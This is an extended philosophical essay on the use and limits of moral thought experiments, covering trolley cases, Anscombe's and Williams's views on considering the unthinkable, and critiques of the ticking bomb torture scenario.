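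His lecture *Moral Conflicts* shows how such feelings could persist when an act is right. A father breaks a promise to take his children on a picnic because he has to show a visitor around the Oxford colleges. Hare suggests that regret is appropriate here but remorse isn't, though he admits some unease, since a man who felt no twinge at all might be a worse person. He also discusses *The Cruel Sea*, a film in which a naval commander has to decide whether to drop depth charges on a suspected submarine while shipwrecked sailors are swimming above it. We would want the commander to be horrified at killing them, even if the decision was right.

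This explains why somebody might condemn the surgeon even if utilitarianism were true. But people would also condemn him if utilitarianism were false and the operation really was wrong, so the explanation doesn't settle whether utilitarianism is true. Hare relied on a separate argument for that. According to Thomas Nagel's review in the London Review of Books, Hare thought the logic of moral words was enough to establish utilitarianism, without any appeal to intuition. If that argument works, Hare can dismiss the verdict on Transplant. Otherwise, his two levels let utilitarians accommodate the verdict but don't show that it is mistaken.

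### Sunstein and the air bags

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument in "Moral Heuristics" (2005), but he begins with mistakes that psychologists have documented. A heuristic is a mental short cut that usually works. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People are judging by resemblance, which often works but here gives a wrong answer that still feels right to many who know the proof.

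Sunstein thinks moral rules of thumb can fail in the same way. He describes an experiment in which people chose between two cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first have a 2 per cent chance of dying. Drivers of the second have a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the air bag will kill them. Most people chose the first car, although it is nearly twice as dangerous. They seem to have followed a rule against being betrayed by something meant to protect them. Sunstein suspects that verdicts against utilitarianism in exotic cases often come from applying sensible rules too broadly.

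The comparison is weaker for Transplant than for the cars. People buy air bags because they want to survive, so anyone who chose the first car did badly by their own standards. To show that the verdict on Transplant is a similar mistake, Sunstein would need to establish that survival is all that matters there too, which people who reach that verdict deny. Probability theory settles the question about Linda, but moral philosophers have no comparable theory that they all accept. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* draws the suitably modest conclusion that psychology can't show that utilitarianism is correct but can cast doubt on some intuitive arguments against it.

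### Wilson's two kinds of validity

In a 2016 article, "Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments", the British philosopher James Wilson borrowed a more useful distinction from experimental science. An experiment is internally valid if what the experimenter changed caused the result, and externally valid if the result also holds outside the laboratory. In Dowding's example, an experimenter alters the hair colour in a candidate's photograph and finds a small effect on votes. Even if the experiment is flawless, its result may not hold in a real election, where voters know much more about the candidates.

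In Peter Singer's drowning child example, you are walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and you can wade in and save her, though your clothes will get muddy. Nearly everyone thinks you must. Singer argued in 1972 that we must also help people starving far away, because we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

To check the internal validity of this case, we need to know why readers say that you must help. The reason could be that you would give up so little, as Singer thinks, or that the child is nearby, or that nobody else is there. We can test these explanations by changing one fact at a time. Suppose ten other people are standing by the pond and none of them moves. If readers still say that you must wade in, being alone isn't the reason.

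The case could pass every check of this kind and still be a poor guide to giving money to charity. Dowding points out that if a child were drowning in the pond every day, you might do better to persuade your neighbours to build a fence. The real question about poverty may then be whether to work for political change, which doesn't come up in a story about one child and one passer-by. (Singer anticipated some of these objections, and spends much of his article on distance and on other people who could help.)

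Stripping complications out of a case makes it easier to interpret but less like anything we will have to decide. Dowding's most extreme example is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's story of an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Almost everyone Haidt asked thought it was wrong, but many gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as the danger to a child. Dowding thinks a philosopher who takes the story at face value can find nothing wrong with what the siblings did. He adds that we can learn nothing from this about real siblings, because contraception fails, secrets get out and nobody can be sure of the psychological effects.

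Physicists simplify too, but they can usually correct for what they leave out. The law of the lever ignores friction, but an engineer who knows the amount of friction can calculate the error. Nobody knows how to calculate the error from leaving risk out of Footbridge. Jonathan Dancy, in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, goes further and calls it hopeless to extract principles from an imaginary case and apply them to a real one. A real case may share every feature that explained our verdict on the imaginary one but also have another feature that changes the verdict.

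This is a serious objection to using Footbridge to set safety rules for trams. It matters less when a case is meant only to refute a universal claim. For that purpose, Transplant needs internal validity and a correct verdict, but it doesn't have to resemble other killings.

### What the defenders claim

Walsh (2011), in *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics*, similarly argues that the legitimacy of a thought experiment depends less on whether the case is possible than on the argument it is used in. Dowding agrees that we should criticise uses of cases rather than cases in general. When Foot compares her driver with her judge, for instance, she doesn't need everyone to share her verdicts. Dowding cites figures from Joshua Greene in which about four-fifths of people approve of turning the trolley and less than a third approve in the contrasting cases. That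 difference needs explaining even though neither verdict is unanimous.

Some cases hardly depend on intuition. In one by the philosopher David Estlund, a patient will live only if one doctor cuts her open and another sews her up. If neither doctor is going to help, neither has a duty to start, since cutting without sewing would kill her and sewing without cutting would only hurt her. Yet the patient dies when she could have been saved. The puzzle comes from how the two choices combine, so it also arises when the doctors are replaced with other people who need to cooperate.

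Dowding is more cautious about refutation. He says that if moral truths were like theorems, one case such as Transplant could overturn a theory. If they are more like scientific theories, the case gives us a strong reason to doubt the theory but doesn't settle the matter alone. One real exception refutes a theory on either view, but on the second we can be less sure that we have found one.

Guy Crain, whose objection to anonymous agents came up earlier, makes two more in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (2023). He argues that trolley cases are about life-and-death decisions that most people never make, so the method ignores most of moral life. He also argues that the cases misdescribe how people decide. An agent in a trolley case makes one isolated choice with full awareness of what she is doing, whereas real people often act from habit, and their mood, upbringing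 and surroundings influence them without their noticing.

Stoner and Swartwood reply that philosophers use strange cases to improve the moral beliefs we rely on in ordinary life, not as models of ordinary decisions. They compare the cases to a randomised trial of a cancer drug. The trial is nothing like a doctor's conversation with a patient about treatment, but it would be absurd for the doctor to object to it for that reason. Researchers run the trial to find out whether the drug works, and the doctor uses the result.

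This answers Crain's complaint about realism, but it doesn't make verdicts as trustworthy as trial results. Researchers count how many patients survive, and the count doesn't depend on whether they expected the drug to work. A philosopher, however, can test a moral belief only against other moral judgements. Trials also have problems with external validity. If a trial excluded everybody over 75, a doctor with an 80-year-old patient would have good reason to be careful with its results.

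Stoner and Swartwood appeal to the Monty Hall problem when discussing everyday ethics. A prize is behind one of three doors. You choose one, and the host opens another with nothing behind it and offers to let you switch. Switching raises your chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, though most people think it makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors instead, and the host opens 98 that you didn't choose, all with nothing behind them, it seems obvious that you should switch. This helps people see that they should also switch with three doors.

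Their moral equivalent is a case of Unger's. Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti, which he has parked beyond the end of a railway siding. He sees a child trapped on the main line in front of a train, and can save the child only by sending the train into the car. He lets the child die. Almost everyone thinks this is monstrous, although many of the same people believe that morality never requires large sacrifices for strangers. Someone who gives up that belief because of this case may have to reconsider an everyday ethical question, how to spend their money each month.

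So Crain is wrong if he thinks dramatic cases can't bear on ordinary life. But an extreme case can also make a wrong answer seem obvious when readers overlook a fact that matters. With the hundred doors, switching helps only because the host knows where the prize is and avoids it. If he opened 98 doors at random and happened to miss the prize, your door and the remaining one would be equally likely to hide it, yet many people would probably feel just as sure that they should switch. We can find that mistake by calculating or by playing the game many times, but in Bob's case we have to argue about whether losing one car to save one child is like giving money every month for the rest of your life.

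Stoner and Swartwood accept that some cases fail because readers can't imagine them properly, or because wording or prejudice distorts the verdict. They also take seriously Crain's worry that students may conclude ethics is only about rare emergencies, but they see this worry as a reason to teach the method better.

### Königs on distrusting similar verdicts

Peter Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, gives a reason to doubt the verdicts that doesn't depend on the cases being far-fetched. He presents the trolley problem as a paradox. People judge Switch and Footbridge differently, but on reflection they may also think the cases have no morally important difference. If there is no such difference, the verdicts should be the same.

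The optimistic solution is to find a difference that explains our verdicts and seems morally important in its own right. Philosophers have been looking for one since Foot, and no proposal has persuaded most of them. Königs prefers the pessimistic solution, that our verdicts depend on things that don't matter morally. His best evidence is Greene's finding that most people think it wrong to push the large man off the footbridge, but a majority think it permissible to drop him onto the track by operating a trapdoor with a switch. In both cases he dies because somebody used his body to stop the trolley. It is hard to think of any principle, let alone a good one, that would allow one and forbid the other.

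Königs infers that we should also distrust our verdicts on similar cases, including those about which people a driverless car should hit. He therefore doubts that the millions of choices people made on the Moral Machine website tell us much about what cars should do. He would start instead from general judgements, for example that killing a person is worse than injuring one, or that drivers shouldn't shift risks onto cyclists and pedestrians.

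Someone might object that verdicts go wrong only because trolley cases are so simple, and that we would judge realistic crashes better. Königs answers that nobody has shown simplicity to be the cause. Realistic crashes also involve risk, which people are notoriously bad at thinking about. Someone might also object that general judgements just summarise verdicts on cases, so they must be equally unreliable. Königs replies that if general judgements do summarise verdicts, they draw on a great many about other subjects, and verdicts on trolley cases are only a tiny fraction of the total.

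The long search for a principle is weaker evidence than the trapdoor finding. People could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones long before anybody wrote down the rules, and linguists still argue about some of them. The trapdoor finding shows that at least one common pair of verdicts is probably inconsistent, but not which of the two to give up. We could decide that pushing the man is permissible, or that opening the trapdoor is wrong.

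Relying on general judgements also has a difficulty. Even one that seems obviously true may need qualifying, and we may never notice this if we ignore verdicts on all far-fetched cases. For example, one judgement on Königs's list is that killing a few people is easier to justify than killing many. When we consider a surgeon who kills one patient to save five, we want to add that killing is different from letting die. Königs leaves some room for such verdicts, since he would accept heavily discounting them instead of ignoring them.

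### "This has no answer" and "my answer proves little"

The strength of a verdict as evidence depends on how reliable your verdicts on similar cases are. Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that killing one person to save five is always permissible, but then judge that the surgeon in Transplant must not operate. Suppose also that if your belief is false, Transplant is one of the exceptions. If your verdicts on cases like this are right nine times out of ten, your confidence in the belief should fall to about 31 per cent. If they are right six times out of ten, it should fall only to about 73 per cent. If they are right only half the time, it should stay at 80 per cent.

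None of these calculations makes the question about the surgeon ill-posed. Even the last one assumes that he either may operate or may not, and that you are bad at telling which. Anyone who claims that the question has no answer has to point to something like a contradiction or a missing fact in the case. Saying that your answer proves little is a claim about you as a judge of the case. It doesn't deny any presupposition of the question, so it isn't a corrective answer, and it gives nobody a reason to withhold a verdict. You can say that the surgeon may not operate and add that you wouldn't give up a well-supported theory because of that verdict.

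If you dismiss verdicts on far-fetched cases, you also have to dismiss the ones you like. A utilitarian who dismisses Transplant as too far-fetched to judge can't also cite most people's willingness to turn the trolley in Switch as evidence for utilitarianism.

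## Moral reasons for refusing to answer

Some people refuse on moral grounds to answer a trolley question, even though they think it has a correct answer and trust themselves to find it. They think a decent person doesn't weigh whether to kill someone innocent, and they don't want to do so even in a seminar.

"Refusing to answer" can mean three things. In Foot's example, a judge can calm a mob by framing an innocent man. The judge can refuse to frame him. He can also refuse even to consider it, and ask himself only how else to calm the mob. Finally, a student who hears about the case can refuse to discuss what the judge should do. Only the student leaves the philosopher's question unanswered, because saying that the judge must not frame the man is an answer.

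### Anscombe and the corrupt mind

Elizabeth Anscombe, who disagreed with Foot about the scarce drug, gave the most famous defence of refusing to consider such acts. In 1956 she protested against Oxford's decision to award Harry Truman an honorary degree. Stuchlik (2024) explains in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* that Anscombe considered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Truman had authorised, to be mass murder.

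Two years later Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, complained that every well-known English moral philosopher since the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had held a view that could permit killing the innocent if the consequences were serious enough. She coined the word "consequentialism" for the outlook she blamed. Jewish and Christian ethics, by contrast, forbids certain acts whatever the consequences. She thought the point of such a strict prohibition was that "you are not to be tempted by fear or hope of consequences".

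Anscombe accepted that consequences sometimes affect what is just. Blowing up a man's machine without his permission is normally unjust, but it may not be if the explosion would divert a flood. She thought other acts, such as getting a court to punish a man for something he clearly hasn't done, are unjust in all circumstances. If someone "really thinks, in advance" that it is an open question whether to rule out such an act, she writes, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

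Anscombe says that we should exclude an act from consideration, namely the execution of the innocent man. *Two Cases of Moral Corruption*, an essay published by Forma de Vida, says that she seems to exclude the *person*, and it is easy to misread her this way, as refusing to talk to anyone who disagrees. Her complaint, as the words "in advance" show, is about people who keep the option open when nobody is threatening them. In a footnote she says that somebody who begins to wonder about it in the actual situation is "merely a normally tempted human being".

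The footnote also discusses a case that came up when Anscombe read the paper to an audience. A government must have an innocent man tried and executed, or its enemies will start a hydrogen bomb war. The case is much like Foot's example of the judge and the mob, but the threat is greater. Anscombe doubted that giving in to people who made such a demand would prevent the war. Above all, she objected to the assumption that the government could only comply or openly defy them, since it might pretend to agree and then arrange for the prisoner to "escape".

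Whoever writes the case can stipulate that there is no way out and that the enemies will keep their word. (If nobody can know in advance what the possibilities will be, as Anscombe says, then nobody can be sure of a way out.) Her moral objection would remain, because she excludes the execution even when there is nothing else to try.

Anscombe's direct answer is therefore that the judge may not frame the man. She also didn't think such questions were malformed. Stuchlik reports that she approved of the philosopher G. E. Moore for asking "Is murder ever right?" If "murder" simply meant wrongful killing, the answer would be no by definition, and she couldn't usefully argue, as she wanted to, that an act was wrong *because* it was murder.

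The Forma de Vida essay points out that Anscombe argued publicly against plenty of views she considered corrupt, even though she did not want to argue with the corrupt mind. It explains her refusal by saying she thought people with such views no longer grasped a concept. Truman's defenders knew that he shared responsibility for the bombs and that the bombs had killed a great many innocent people, but they failed to see this as murder. On this view, it is more useful to remind them what murder is than to attack their premises one by one.

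That may be a fair account of Truman's defenders, but it doesn't fit someone who hears about the hydrogen bombs, agrees that the execution would be murder, and asks whether one murder might be justified to prevent millions of deaths. This person seems to understand the concept.

### Does rehearsing bad choices make people worse?

Earlier in the paper, Anscombe makes a separate claim that evidence could settle. She says that people seem to be asked to consider improbable situations in order to get them to decide, hypothetically, to do something bad. She has no doubt that this predisposes them to consent to similar acts, or to praise those who commit them, "when the desperate circumstances imagined don't hold at all". She adds that they will do so as long as their crowd does too. For example, someone who has agreed in a seminar to frame one man to prevent a nuclear war might later find it easier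 to accept a government framing a man to avoid embarrassment.

Anscombe offers no evidence for this, but the British philosopher Bernard Williams later described how something like it could happen. People who get used to comparing extreme situations may start to see them as the top end of a scale rather than as exceptions. The reasoning that seemed to justify killing one person to save a million then seems to apply, with smaller numbers, to everything else. Williams stressed that this doesn't follow logically. You can think that any rule might give way to a terrible enough disaster without thinking that consequences settle every case.

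Some teachers share Anscombe's worry. In *The effects of thinking the unthinkable*, Jules van Schaijik (2011) wrote that extensive use of extreme cases in the classroom tends to weaken the moral principles students arrive with. This is one person's impression, and he doesn't compare these students with others who never discussed such cases.

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Horne, Powell and Hummel found a change in the opposite direction. They gave people a dilemma in which the great majority judged it wrong to choose the action with the best result. Afterwards, people were less attached to a utilitarian principle they had strongly endorsed, and the change lasted for several hours.

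The result is less surprising given that Thomson wrote Transplant and Footbridge expecting people to say no, as most do. Anscombe is therefore wrong if she thinks hypothetical cases always invite a decision to do something bad. Her description fits Driver and Switch better, since the usual verdict in those cases is that you may kill someone.

A proper test of Anscombe's prediction would have to last longer than a single session. Researchers could have a random half of a large class discuss cases like Switch, wait a few months, and then ask all the students about a real official who had killed an innocent person without any such emergency. If the students who had discussed the cases were more willing to excuse the official, that would give Anscombe's prediction some support, and teachers would have a good reason to use fewer of these cases or to use them more carefully. But it would not change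 the correct answer to the trolley question, if there is one.

### Williams on the unthinkable

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of a 1973 book written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, Williams describes a man for whom the unthinkable is itself a moral category.

Some acts are unthinkable for this man, meaning that he wouldn't consider doing them. Often they wouldn't even occur to him, and he would think it dishonourable to treat them as options. Most people are like this to some extent. A couple who can't pay their mortgage might consider selling the car or taking in a lodger, but not poisoning a rich aunt. If they told us they had considered poisoning her and decided that on balance it wasn't worth it, their decision wouldn't reassure us, because they had treated murder as an option.

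The man also finds some *situations* unthinkable. He thinks they are so monstrous that expecting moral reasoning to produce an answer would be insane, and that spending time working out what he would do in them would be insane or at best frivolous. Williams writes that unless a situation is at least minimally sane, "it is insanity to carry the decorum of sanity into it". A utilitarian, by contrast, will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one.

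A question isn't ill-posed just because it asks about an act we find unthinkable. The couple who find poisoning the aunt unthinkable can still say at once that they may not do it. But if moral reasoning gives no answer in a monstrous situation, then "Which should you do?" has no correct answer, and saying so would be a corrective answer.

This is hard to believe even of Williams's own example. The one extra victim has as much to lose as any of the others, so if somebody could choose only between the two massacres, it would surely matter that they chose the smaller. The man is right that there would be something grotesque about comparing the two calmly, but a person can be disgusted by a question and still know the answer.

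Williams asked readers to take this man seriously, but he didn't endorse everything the man thinks, and he left further questions about the unthinkable aside. He also didn't side with Anscombe on absolute prohibitions. He found it unclear how anyone could have much faith in a list of acts that are right or wrong whatever the consequences, unless they supposed that the list had supernatural backing.

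### Jim and Pedro

A few pages after describing the man who won't think about certain acts, Williams presents a case that requires readers to consider one. Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied up twenty inhabitants, chosen at random, and are about to shoot them as a warning to people who protest against the government. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one of the prisoners himself, in which case the others will go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty as planned. Jim wonders whether he could seize a gun and threaten the soldiers, but they would clearly then kill him and all the prisoners. The prisoners and the other villagers are begging him to accept. Williams asks what Jim should do.

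Williams thinks a utilitarian will say that Jim should obviously shoot. He supposes that this is probably the right answer, but denies that it is obvious. In his view, utilitarians overlook the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. If Jim refuses and Pedro shoots, the deaths are in some sense an outcome of Jim's refusal, but Jim hasn't *made* Pedro shoot. Williams wants any decision, even a decision to shoot, to take this difference seriously. He also says it would hardly be adequate for Jim to reply that the whole thing was none of his business.

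Readers therefore have to treat killing an innocent person as an option, and many will conclude that Jim should take it. Williams admits that philosophers' examples cut off alternatives arbitrarily and hide how the agent got into the situation, and he invites anyone who minds this to rework the story in more detail. But he says the discussion has to stop with anyone who thinks imagined situations are always misleading. He suspects that such a person couldn't discuss real conduct either, because we often judge what somebody did by asking what we would think if the circumstances had been a little different.

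Williams never claimed much for the story of Jim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* quotes him later describing such material as "extremely schematic". He used the story to show that utilitarianism leaves out part of people's moral experience. To see this, readers have to imagine being Jim and notice what troubles them.

Williams doubted whether Jim himself should reason like this. With the prisoners in front of him, Jim probably wouldn't have time to reach a well-grounded decision, and Williams thought it might not even be decent to try. Anscombe takes nearly the opposite position in her footnote. She is lenient towards someone who wavers when the threat is real, but severe on anyone who leaves the matter open beforehand. Williams leaves the matter open in print, but doesn't want Jim to theorise about the value of human life while facing the prisoners.

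An absolutist, who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, would say that Jim must not shoot. In *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* (2004), the philosopher Sabina Lovibond suggests that such a person would see Jim as tempted to do wrong, though the temptation is hard to recognise because his motive is kindness. Lovibond adds that treating Williams as a clear example of the philosophers Anscombe was attacking would be misleading, since most of his argument is against consequentialism.

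Critics often accuse people like Jim of caring more about clean hands than about the twenty prisoners. Williams discusses this charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, where the person accused says that others will no doubt bring evil about, but at least it won't come about through him. In the 1973 essay, Williams answers that the charge adds nothing to the argument. If Jim thinks shooting would be wrong, his horror expresses that belief, and calling it squeamishness doesn't show the belief is false. The critic is only inviting Jim to see his horror as a utilitarian would, as an unpleasant feeling that counts for very little against nineteen lives.

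The answer also applies to people who refuse to discuss the case. Accusing them of squeamishness doesn't show that they are wrong to refuse, but we can't tell from their disgust, however sincere, whether Jim may shoot.

### Pincoffs on quandaries

The American philosopher Edmund Pincoffs objected to the whole genre of moral dilemmas in "Quandary Ethics" (1971). He thought modern moral philosophers assumed that ethics is about situations where it is hard to know what to do, and that its purpose is to help people resolve them. Aristotle and many other earlier writers were more interested in what sort of person to be and how people become that way.

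Character partly determines which problems a person has. An honest cashier who finds an unlocked till doesn't face a dilemma about whether to take the money. Character can also affect what someone should do once a problem arises. Pincoffs argued that people have to consider their own standards and ideals as well as the rules that apply to everybody. For example, a doctor who has promised herself never to leave a town during an epidemic may rightly expect herself to stay without thinking that every doctor must. A question about what an unspecified "agent" should do leaves out the character and ideals that can affect the answer.

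Pincoffs's complaint is mainly about emphasis. If he is right, a philosophy course should spend more time on honesty and courage and less on trolley cases, but he hasn't found a fault in Switch. People of good character also still face hard cases. The doctors Foot wrote about might be very kind and fair and still have too little of a drug. Parents who want to raise just children need some idea of what justice requires when two people's claims conflict, and they can hardly get it without thinking about such a conflict.

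### Hooker's charge and Lovibond's reply

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the British philosopher Brad Hooker quotes Anscombe's remark about the corrupt mind and comments in a footnote that it is a paradigm of begging the question, which means assuming what one is supposed to prove. Hooker and his opponents disagree about whether some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, so calling people corrupt for leaving this open assumes that Anscombe's side is right.

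Lovibond replies that Anscombe isn't arguing. Anscombe says she doesn't want to argue, and Lovibond asks what more she could have done to make this clear. Lovibond seems right about the sentence, which can't be a circular argument if it isn't an argument. But her reply doesn't help anyone who sincerely wants to know whether the prohibition is absolute. If Anscombe gives no reason to believe that it is, they learn only that she believes it.

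People with terrible convictions can also refuse to argue. An inquisitor could say, perhaps just as sincerely, that only a corrupt mind would question whether to burn heretics. Anscombe herself criticises the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler for exalting conscience without noticing that a man's conscience may tell him to do "the vilest things". She even says that it must generally be good for anyone to think that they may be hopelessly wrong in some way they can't see, which is difficult to do while exempting one's most important beliefs.

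Anscombe's defenders can answer that everybody exempts some beliefs from reconsideration. We wouldn't call a historian closed-minded for declining to debate whether Napoleon existed each time somebody denies it. But the historian could produce letters, portraits and a tomb if needed. To defend the absolute prohibition similarly, Anscombe would need to explain why a just person is a good one and why it is bad for us to act unjustly. She admits that she can't yet do this, because it would take an account of human nature and flourishing that philosophers don't have.

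So she may be entitled to her certainty, and may even be right, without being able to show that she is right to someone who doubts her. A person who refuses to let a case count against a belief can't offer the belief's survival as evidence that it is true.

### Bennett on killing and consequences

In *Whatever the Consequences* (1966), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett challenged the prohibition itself. His main case is the operation that Foot discussed a year later. A woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes the head of her unborn child. If he doesn't operate, he can deliver the child alive after her death. Bennett presents this as something that can happen, so Anscombe couldn't dismiss it as a situation that nobody will ever get into.

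Bennett argues against the principle that it is always wrong to kill an innocent human being, whatever the consequences of not doing so. The principle implies that the surgeon must let the woman die rather than kill the child. Since one of them will die whatever he does, it gives this result only if we count the child's death as something he does and the woman's death as a mere consequence of what he doesn't do.

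Bennett explains this difference, roughly, by the number of movements open to the surgeon that would lead to each death. Only the few that make up the operation would lead to the child's death, while nearly all the others, including walking out or standing still, would lead to the woman's. He can't see why the number of possible movements should matter morally.

The child's death may be more certain or more immediate than the woman's, but killing does not always differ from letting die in this way. If certainty is what matters, it may be permissible to take a small risk of killing one innocent person when several people would almost certainly die otherwise. A principle based on certainty can't then hold regardless of the consequences.

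Anscombe could have given a better reply using the doctrine of double effect. She thought Sidgwick was obviously wrong to say that we intend every consequence we foresee. In her example, a man who supports a child can stay out of prison only by doing something disgraceful. If he accepts prison, he foresees that the child will lose his support but doesn't intend it. An absolutist could similarly say that the surgeon who operates intends to kill, while the one who refrains only foresees a death.

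Foot's hospital gas case shows that the distinction doesn't explain every verdict, and one can dispute whether the surgeon intends the child's death or only needs the child's head to be smaller. Even so, Bennett has shown only that someone who defends the prohibition needs to say what makes an act a killing and why that matters, not that the surgeon may operate. It is hard to meet that demand without discussing cases.

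### What an absolutist still has to discuss

It can be wise to refuse to consider an act that isn't always wrong. On Hare's two-level view, for instance, a utilitarian can praise a judge who never thinks of framing anyone and still believe that framing someone would be right in some imaginary case. Conversely, a judge might agonize over whether to frame someone and rightly refuse.

Lovibond suggests that two intellectual virtues may conflict here. Steadfastness is good in someone who has to resist a threat, and imaginative range is good in someone trying to understand a situation, but perhaps nobody can fully have both.

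Refusing to discuss cases is a particular problem for absolutists, because they need to know what the prohibition covers. Anscombe says that someone with her view deals with a borderline case by asking whether the act would be murder, for example. She thought that this might lead people to "stretch a point on the circumference", but that it wouldn't let them destroy the centre. Stuchlik shows that she spent years trying to work out what makes a killing murder, which meant dealing with capital punishment and with civilians killed in attacks on military targets.

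On her view, Transplant is presumably at the centre. The surgeon would intentionally kill an innocent man, and we know without further discussion that he may not do this. Driver is much closer to the circumference, since the driver steers away from five people and only foresees that the tram will hit the one. An absolutist has to think about this case to know whether it is murder.

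## The ticking bomb case as a rejected hypothetical

People who say that torture is always wrong are often asked about the ticking bomb case. The police are holding a man who has hidden a bomb in a city. It will go off soon, he won't tell them where it is, and torturing him is the only way to find out in time. May they torture him? Politicians and lawyers have relied on this case in arguments about real interrogations, and many philosophers who accept other invented cases think we should stop using this one.

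In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, McMahan quotes an early, less neat version of the case that the political philosopher Michael Walzer published in 1973. A political leader has to decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel who "knows or probably knows" the location of several bombs, which are in apartment buildings and will explode within a day. The leader gives the order, although he believes torture is always wrong. Walzer was asking whether politics can require people to do wrong, and McMahan knows of nobody who objected to the example at the time.

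Later writers raised the stakes and removed the "probably". Fritz Allhoff, a philosopher who defends the case, quotes two of them in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* (2009). In 1978 Henry Shue imagined a fanatic who has hidden a nuclear device in central Paris. Michael Levin, writing in *Newsweek*, imagined that an atomic bomb on Manhattan will detonate at noon and that the police catch the terrorist at ten that morning.

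The modern case usually relies on seven stipulations:

1. The threat is real.
2. The police have the right person.
3. He knows where the bomb is.
4. He will tell the truth if they torture him, and won't otherwise.
5. There is time to find the bomb and disarm it.
6. Nothing else would work.
7. It happens once, and the torture has no bad effects on anyone but the captive.

### Leaving facts out and putting false ones in

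The ticking bomb case's fictitious premises may be a better target for criticism than its abstractness, which critics often object to. O'Neill (1993), in *Justice, gender and international boundaries*, argues that abstraction is unavoidable and that the trouble comes from relying on fictitious premises. Abstraction leaves out facts, while idealisation adds falsehoods. A railway map that omits the hills is abstract, but one that shows a nonexistent bridge is idealised and would mislead passengers who rely on it.

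In *Torture in Dreamland*, Shue (2006) applied this distinction to the ticking bomb case. He had accepted in 1978 that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like the one in Paris, but he came to think that such cases tell us little about real interrogations. The case is idealised, because the police have the right man and he promptly tells them the truth, and abstract, because it leaves out the organisation that real torturers belong to.

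Shue defined the terms slightly differently from O'Neill. For him, idealisation adds something positive to an example, while abstraction deletes something negative. Hope (2016), in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, calls this a misreading and nonsensical. Stipulating a world without slavery, for example, could be described as either adding freedom or deleting domination. O'Neill's version avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on whether a description omits a fact or misstates it.

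It can still be hard to tell whether an author has only left out a detail or is relying on a false assumption. For example, an author may not mention where the interrogator learned to torture. That is only an omission, but if readers conclude that torture takes no training, they believe something false, and the author may have been counting on that.

In Levin's story, though, the terrorist does know where the bomb is. That premise can be false only when someone applies the verdict to a real prisoner, who may know nothing. So calling the case idealised is a good objection to applying the verdict in this way, but it doesn't show that Levin's question has no correct answer.

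### Torture as a practice

Luban (2005) argues in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* that ticking bomb stories rest on assumptions that amount to "intellectual fraud", because the people who tell them present torture as a rare emergency measure and then use our reaction to defend it as an institution.

Luban attributes the case's popularity to its effect on an opponent of torture. Once you admit that you would torture this one man, you seem to have given up your principle, and all that remains is "haggling about the price". He compares this to persuading a vegetarian to eat one oyster on the grounds that it has no nervous system. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele describes the same sequence in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*. Once we accept that some number of lives would justify torture, the debate moves to how many, and in a war on terrorism the number can always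 be enormous.

Luban's main objection is to the seventh stipulation. Governments act through policies and training, so a government that wants torture to be available in an emergency has to prepare for it by training people to use the techniques and to overcome the normal revulsion against hurting others. Doctors may have to keep captives alive until they talk. Luban asks whether we want universities to offer courses in torture and companies to compete to make the equipment.

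The person who decides whether a prisoner knows about a bomb also usually won't be the one who tortures him. Luban draws on sociological work on bureaucracies, where superiors like to leave the details to subordinates, partly to avoid knowing too much. At Abu Ghraib, the American prison in Iraq, intelligence officers told guards to make sure a prisoner had "a bad night". An official who agonises over the decision, as Walzer's leader does, may be several ranks removed from the torture itself.

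Luban also argues that torture tends to spread. He says that Israeli interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives by 1999, when the country's Supreme Court retreated from its earlier acceptance of milder methods. In Argentina's "Dirty War", terrorist cells fled when a member had been missing for 48 hours, so interrogators had a real deadline. Many of them had qualms at first, but by the end these had gone, and young officers were betting on whom they could kidnap to rape and torture.

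We can't tell from such examples how often torture spreads, since a government that tortured one person in secret and then stopped would probably leave no record. But even if torture doesn't always spread, a substantial risk that it will makes a law permitting it very different from a single decision to torture one man.

A police officer might improvise the torture without any institution. That would preserve the seventh stipulation but weaken the fourth, because an officer who has never tortured anyone is less likely to get the truth out of a fanatic within two hours, and an officer who is skilled at torture has presumably practised it.

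### How seven likely conditions become unlikely

Fried objects to certainty in trolley cases generally. The ticking bomb case requires certainty about more things than most, and even modest doubts about each add up quickly. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each is above 50%.

| Condition | Probability | Probability that this and all earlier conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | 95% | 95% |
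| The police have the right person | 90% | 86% |
| He knows where the bomb is | 90% | 77% |
| He will tell the truth only under torture | 70% | 54% |
| There is time | 80% | 43% |
| Nothing else would work | 80% | 34% |
| It happens once, with no wider effects | 80% | 28% |

An official who finds each condition likely should therefore think that at least one probably fails. If each had a probability of 90 per cent, all seven would hold only 48 per cent of the time.

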